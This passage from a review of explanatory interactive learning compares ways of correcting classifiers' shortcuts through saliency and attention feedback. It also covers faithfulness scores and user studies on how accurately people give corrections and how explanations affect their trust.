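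| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask (another gradient penalty) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff shows the network each image twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the box shuffled, and penalises differences between the features it computes. It had by far the best AUC, not much below the 0.76 that ordinary training reached on data without the shortcut. However, its maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than those of the uncorrected network. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

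The view of an X-ray changes how the lungs, the shoulders and the edges of the picture look, so a network can recognise the view from inside the box. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a shortcut inside the box. When they planted a shortcut in a separate corner of artificial images, the maps and the predictions improved together. In a second set of X-rays, where the shortcut was the hospital, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the predictions, but shuffling the surroundings gave the highest AUC and left the overlap about the same.

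They doubt whether saliency maps can reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. This conclusion may be too broad, because their datasets were small and the shifts between training and testing were large. The results still show that a poor overlap score is a weak reason to reject a correction, especially when the shortcut has no specific location.

### Better behaviour with less faithful explanations

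A correction can even make explanations *less* faithful by a standard measure while the network improves. Dembinsky and colleagues deleted pixels from each image, 5% at a time, in two orders: from the map's highest-ranked pixels down, and from its lowest-ranked pixels up. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their score is

DDS = Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) ((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³

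where *n* is the number of steps. After step *i*, *M*ᵢ is 1 if the network still predicts the original class when the highest-ranked pixels go first, and 0 if it doesn't. *L*ᵢ is the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.17, so the early deletions dominate.

For example, the ResNet trained on corner patches with a 95% match was more accurate with random patches after training with all four objectives. It also did better on the clothes alone and worse on the patch alone, and its maps concentrated more on the clothes. But the faithfulness score fell for the explanation methods.

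The researchers attribute this to the correction shifting the maps towards the clothes more than it shifted the network. Before the correction, a map could score well by highlighting the patch, because deleting the patch quickly changed the prediction. Afterwards, the maps mostly highlighted the clothes, but the network was still somewhat sensitive to the patch.

The kind of evidence a network uses may also affect the score. A network that recognises a coat by its overall shape can probably lose 5% of the pixels and still give the same answer, while one that relies on a small patch can't. The score could then fall even if the map described both networks equally well. This might help explain why sufficiency lowered the score for all six explanation methods on the backgrounds with a 95% match, where it had improved both accuracy and foreground preference. So a lower score after a correction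 is not enough reason to undo it.

### Attention that looks right

Ying and colleagues tried supervising their model's own attention weights, which seem a better target for feedback because the prediction uses them. Early experiments suggested that the supervision was ineffective, and they didn't pursue it.

Hundal and colleagues describe their method, CAMAL, as attention supervision, but it supervises a Grad-CAM map. The training loss is the map's average value outside the object's outline minus its average value inside. Because Grad-CAM is post-hoc, CAMAL's results can't show whether correcting built-in attention works, but they do show that a map can improve a lot without much effect on accuracy. On the photographs of pets, CAMAL's maps matched the animals far better than maps trained on CLIP's masks did, but a vision transformer was 85.5% accurate with CAMAL and 85.9% accurate with the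 CLIP masks. CAMAL was more accurate than training on the CLIP masks in only 9 of 18 combinations of network and dataset.

CAMAL was more accurate than training without masks in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the feedback may well help. However, the test photographs come from the same collections as the training photographs, so any shortcut in a collection would work on both.

Hundal and colleagues also report that CAMAL makes the maps more faithful. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, the network lost confidence faster. The area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller than with the CLIP masks and 13.6% smaller than without masks. But CAMAL's maps rank the animal's pixels first, and deleting the animal would reduce the confidence of almost any network that recognises animals. The researchers could check whether this explains the faster drop by deleting the same pixels from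 images given to an ordinary network.

Attention maps that always look sensible can also make errors harder to find. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, asked people to predict whether a model would answer a question about a photograph correctly. They tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the photograph. But the model's attention matched human attention about as well when its answer was wrong (rank correlation 0.31) as when it was right (0.32).

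The researchers then trained a separate module to produce attention maps like people's. These "human-like" maps are post-hoc because the model's answer doesn't depend on them. They matched human attention much better, with correlations of 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, but they made nearly every answer look well founded. As an alternative, the researchers searched the model's own attention for the component that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its correlations with human attention were lower, at 0.35 and 0.31, but the gap between them was a clearer sign of error by the paper's statistical test.

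In the user study, both types of map came with an *error map*, which highlights areas that the separate module associates with mistakes. The table shows how often people predicted correctly.

| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
| Ordinary attention | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Selected attention and error map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
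| Human-like map and error map | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

People who saw the human-like maps caught fewer of the model's errors than those who saw the selected attention, but recognised more of its right answers. In other words, they were between five and six points more likely to trust the model whether it was right or wrong. This is a bad trade for someone who is looking for errors to correct. (No group saw the human-like maps without error maps, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.)

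The same could happen to a built-in map after several rounds of feedback. If training makes it highlight the person in every photograph, it becomes less useful for finding the next error.

### A test for bounded logit attention

These doubts also apply to bounded logit attention (BLA). Satriani and colleagues judged their corrected BLA networks by how well the maps overlapped the outlines of people, and by accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The same background cues may predict the labels in those photographs too, so neither measure shows whether the networks stopped using them. The researchers did not test this by changing a known shortcut while keeping the rest of the image the same.

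The clothes dataset of Dembinsky and colleagues would suit this, since software can swap the patch, background or tint of any image. The experiment would need at least these networks, all with the same convolutional layers:

1. a BLA network trained without the shortcut
2. a BLA network trained with the shortcut and not corrected
3. a BLA network corrected through its attention map
4. a network with the same feedback on the same map, but whose prediction uses all the cells
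5. a network without BLA, corrected through Grad-CAM
6. a BLA network corrected with masks from other images

The feedback on BLA should push the raw scores of cells outside the mask below zero, since the finished module drops exactly the cells with negative scores. Penalising the softmax weights would be less direct. With the multiplier of 0.1 from the original BLA experiments, a cell with a score of −2 still has 82% of the weight of a cell that the module keeps.

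The main measure, taken from *Stable but Wrong*, would be how often the prediction changes when only the shortcut changes. Suppose this happens for 40% of the images before the correction, 15% after it, and 1% in the network trained on images without the shortcut. The correction would then have removed most, but not all, of the reliance on the shortcut. With the dataset's 5,000 test images, the standard error of the 15% would be about half a percentage point.

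The researchers could then repeat the swap while holding the attention map fixed. If 14% of the predictions still changed, nearly all the remaining influence would reach the classifier through the features of the selected cells, which can contain information from elsewhere in the image. Fixing this would require changes to the layers below. If almost no predictions changed, the shortcut would act through the choice of cells, and correcting the map could plausibly fix it.

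Comparing the third network with the fourth would show whether it matters that the prediction uses the map. The sixth network would show whether it matters what the user marked. The colour cast would add a case where feedback on the map should fail, because the selected cells contain the tint too. If sensitivity to the tint fell anyway, it would probably be a general side effect of the additional training, like the gains that question-answering models made with random feedback.

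## What happens when people give the feedback

Most of the comparisons so far used simulated feedback, which assumes a user who notices every error and marks it exactly. Teso and Kersting describe their simulated corrections as "correct and complete", but expect real ones to be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts. Schramowski and colleagues name two assumptions behind XIL, faithful user feedback and faithful explanations.

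Some of the earlier studies involved people, but the 54 who rated dog-breed classifiers and the 62 who compared BLA maps with others did not correct anything. The 43 people who edited attention maps for Mitsuhara and colleagues did make corrections, but the researchers evaluated the retrained networks, not how well people edited the maps.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let users correct a model using both post-hoc and built-in explanations. The closest is *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), in which 24 people tried interactive explanations of image models. They could, for example, edit a photograph through drop-down menus and see how the prediction and explanation changed. But the explanations were mock-ups, and there was no model to correct. The evidence about people comes from studies that each used one kind of explanation.

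### Redrawing a model's attention

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) let people redraw a model's built-in attention map. The model answers questions about photographs. It weights the image features by this 14×14 map, combines the result with the question, and picks one of 3,000 answers.

Ninety people, in six groups of 15, predicted whether the model would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations. Another saw the attention map, made a prediction, and learned whether the model was right. This group then drew a new map, from which the model computed a second answer. They tried to correct the first answer if it was wrong and to change it if it was right.

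People who redrew the maps were more confident in their initial predictions than the other groups that saw explanations, but their predictions were less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that this is because the map controls only the image features, while the answer also depends on the wording of the question. Lack of practice may also have contributed, since sessions lasted at most an hour and people who redrew maps completed about 68 trials each, compared with 122 for those who only looked at them.

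They were better at predicting the model's second answer. But by then they had seen the correct answer and the model's first attempt, so this improvement doesn't show that redrawing taught them much about the model.

### When an edit changes the answer

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested editing on a bird classifier. The classifier finds the 50 most similar training photographs, divides the new photograph into 7×7 patches, and compares matching patches to choose a species. Their interface, CHM-Corr++, lets a user choose which patches the classifier uses and immediately shows the new prediction.

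Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's *original* answer, which was right for half of the photographs. Their decisions were correct 72.68% of the time with static explanations and 73.57% of the time with editing, which is not a significant difference. Editing didn't help them catch errors either. They rejected 60.13% of the wrong answers with static explanations and 59.39% with editing.

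An edit shows that the classifier's answer depends on certain patches, but not which answer is right. In one example, the classifier answers "Summer Tanager" when the user selects the bird's body, and "Cardinal" when the user adds the beak. A user who knows that a cardinal's beak is distinctive can see that the second answer is better. Without that knowledge, the user has no way to choose between the two, except perhaps by treating the change as a sign that the classifier is unsure.

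Participants' decisions are consistent with this strategy:

| Original answer | After the user's edits | Correct decisions about the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right answer | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.43% |

People accepted an answer more often if it stayed the same after their edits, whether it was right or wrong. When their edits changed the classifier's answer to the right species, people still accepted the original wrong answer about a third of the time.

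The paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Right answers changed in about 26% of cases and wrong answers in 53–72%. A user who accepted every answer that stayed the same and rejected every answer that changed would therefore be right 64–73% of the time, about as often as people with static explanations already were.

These results may not apply to a user who knows the right label, as XIL usually assumes. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that most of the birds were well centred and clearly visible, so the classifier's attention was often good enough already. Editing it might help more with a classifier that relies on the background.

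### Trust in a model that shows its reasons

The user study in the original XIL paper tested whether explanations affect trust. Teso and Kersting showed 17 undergraduates a simulated system learning to classify 3×3 black-and-white images. An image was positive if both top corners were white. The students watched three sessions of five rounds each. Every session used the same images and predictions, and the predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

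One of the three sessions had no explanations. In the other two, highlights marked the two most relevant pixels. In one of these, the highlights stayed on the correct corners from the fourth round on, and in the other they never settled there. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered "yes" to each question.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations became correct | Explanations stayed wrong |
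|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Wrong explanations made students doubt the system's accuracy as well as its rule, even though its predictions were the same in every session. The sample is tiny. Each student also saw all three sessions, so the contrast between the sessions may have exaggerated the differences.

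Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study with 106 people and randomly assigned each person to one version. The system classified 30 images, and its accuracy rose in stages from 50% to 100%. Correct explanations could raise trust while accuracy was still low. Explanations that came to show a wrong rule reduced trust even when the predictions were right.

This is encouraging for XIL, which depends on users caring when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so there was no real model that the explanations could misdescribe. Participants in both studies only watched, so neither study tested whether people can give useful corrections.

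### Switching off parts of a text classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had people change a model in *FIND*. Their neural networks turn a text into 30 numbers, called features, and predict a class from them. For each feature, a post-hoc method called layer-wise relevance propagation finds the phrases in the training data that activate it most. The user sees these phrases as a word cloud.

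Ten crowdworkers judged which class each word cloud suggested, if any. If the majority vote didn't match the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature. The network's class probabilities are

*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*)

where *f* contains the features, *W* and *b* are learned, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *Q* starts with ones everywhere, and disabling a feature sets its column to zero. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data. The word clouds are post-hoc, but the features are part of the calculation, so disabling one removes its contribution to every prediction.

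The clearest success was with a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups. It had learned to use the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith" and "Gregg". The crowdworkers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on separate web pages about religion. One would expect this result from removing a shortcut that works only in the original data.

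The votes reduced gender bias in a classifier that identified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, but increased it in a classifier of abusive messages. In the biography classifier, the gender gap fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

Many features in the abuse classifier responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Crowdworkers reasonably judged these features' word clouds relevant to abuse, so the features stayed. When the researchers retrained the final layer, the classifier may have come to rely on them more. A single annotator then disabled every feature whose word cloud contained gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered the F1 score by 4% on the original dataset. The crowdworkers could only keep or disable a whole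 feature, so they couldn't remove its response to gender without losing its response to abuse.

### What users want and expect

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) examined whether seeing explanations makes people want to correct a model. In two experiments, each with 180 crowdworkers, a naive Bayes classifier sorted emails about hockey and baseball. It was 76.5% accurate in one experiment and 94.4% in the other.

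Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Half the participants saw the three words that most influenced the classifier. These came directly from the classifier's word probabilities, so the explanation was closer to built-in than post-hoc. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words that should matter.

People wanted to give feedback whether or not they saw explanations. They rated its importance at 6.4 out of 7 for the weaker classifier and 6.3 for the stronger one. With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration, often because the highlighted words looked wrong, while the chance to give feedback reduced it. With the stronger classifier, people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

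The researchers applied the feedback only after the study. Corrected labels raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Seeing explanations changed the improvement by less than 0.2 percentage points. Explanations did affect which words people chose. With explanations, 28% of their words matched the classifier's own, compared with 21% without.

Most people can name words about hockey without knowing what the classifier uses, so the explanations added little. Explanations would probably help more with a shortcut that users wouldn't think of, such as the names in the newsgroup posts.

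Many participants also expected the classifier to improve on its own. Among those who gave no feedback on the weaker classifier, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Some said it would learn from its mistakes.

Giving feedback can also change how accurate a system seems. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) simulated a system that draws boxes around objects in photographs. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. All groups thought the system got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed constant.

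When people instead corrected lists of words that indicated the topic of a text, the researchers found no such loss of trust, and all groups thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, unlike judging whether an object is inside a box. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Whether or not it is correct, users' impressions that their corrections worked are poor evidence that the system improved.

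### How accurately people mark an explanation

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, measured the quality of people's corrections in two experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, and a box that supposedly showed which part of the photograph had led a fictitious classifier to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

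In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were exactly right, 20% covered a quarter of the face, and 20% missed it completely, so the boxes covered 65% of the face on average before anyone corrected them. After people gave feedback, coverage rose to 88% on easy photographs but fell to 62% on difficult ones.

People also moved boxes that were already right. Average coverage rose from 12.5% to 69% for wrong boxes, but for right boxes it fell from 100% to 80% overall and to 67% on difficult photographs. If training treated everything outside a user's box as irrelevant, this feedback would train the model to ignore part of the face.

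The blur and the time limit made the task harder than reviewing ordinary photographs, though perhaps not harder than reviewing X-rays. In other respects it was easier than looking for an unknown shortcut, because the box was always the right size and everyone knew that the face was the relevant part.

Pesenti and colleagues mainly tested whether the order of errors matters. For one group of participants, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Average coverage was 75–76% in all three groups, though people who saw many errors early were slightly less likely to accept wrong boxes on difficult photographs. In the second experiment, people completed two sessions with a simulated update in between, and coverage in the second session was 78% regardless of what they had seen in the first.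 The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more than the order of errors. The researchers conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for XIL, which seems fair for tasks like this one.

### Marking the object or the shortcut

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared feedback that marks a valid region the model ignores with feedback that marks an irrelevant region it uses. They simulated both kinds with exact masks on pictures of clothes with small squares in the corners, and trained the network so that its Grad-CAM maps fit the feedback. Overlap in the table ranges from 0 to 1.

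| Feedback | Map's overlap with the garment | Map's overlap with the square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.65% |
| Garment marked | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.20% |
| Square marked | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.53% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that marking the irrelevant region is more valuable than marking the relevant one. It produced clearly better maps, but the difference in accuracy was small, and both kinds of feedback made the network less accurate than no feedback. Feedback also lowered accuracy on a second dataset, where all squares for a class were in the same corner. Accuracy fell from 88.00% to 84.50% with the garment marked and to 86.21% with the square marked.

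The network may have needed little correction. On similar pictures, the uncorrected network of Friedrich and colleagues was only 58.3% accurate because the squares misled it, while this one reached almost 88% and its maps barely highlighted the square. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which kind of feedback is better at removing a shortcut. Hagos and colleagues planned to compare the two kinds with real users.

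### Examples that flatter the model

Even a careful user can correct only the examples they see. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) show in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* that when a system chooses which examples to show, users can think it is better than it is, a problem they call *narrative bias*.

Their artificial dataset has 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. The classifier starts with five labelled points, which cover only a few of the red clusters. It then selects the points where it is least certain for the user to label, as many XIL systems do. These points lie around the edges of the red clusters it has already found. Everywhere else it predicts blue with high confidence, so it never selects points from the clusters it has missed. As training continues, its predictions and explanations for the selected points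 improve, and the user may conclude that it works well everywhere.

In their alternative, the user chooses the examples. The system summarises the classifier's behaviour as ten groups of points, each with a typical example and a predicted label, and the user looks for a group where the classifier does badly. The researchers simulated users who pick group *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(θ*m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θ*m*ⱼ)

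where *m*ᵢ is the number of misclassified points in the group and θ is how well the user understands the summary. With two groups, one containing ten errors and the other none, a user with θ = 0 picks the worse group half the time. With θ = 0.1 the probability is 73%, and with θ = 1 it is almost 100%.

The classifier learned much faster this way than by querying uncertain points, and even θ = 0.1 brought a significant improvement. But the user was simulated and always picked a misclassified point within the chosen group if there was one. Real users would have to find such points themselves.

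Showing people confident predictions instead of uncertain ones would not necessarily solve the problem. Satriani and colleagues selected predictions that were both confident and correct. These can reveal when a model used a shortcut to reach a right answer, but they exclude every confident mistake.
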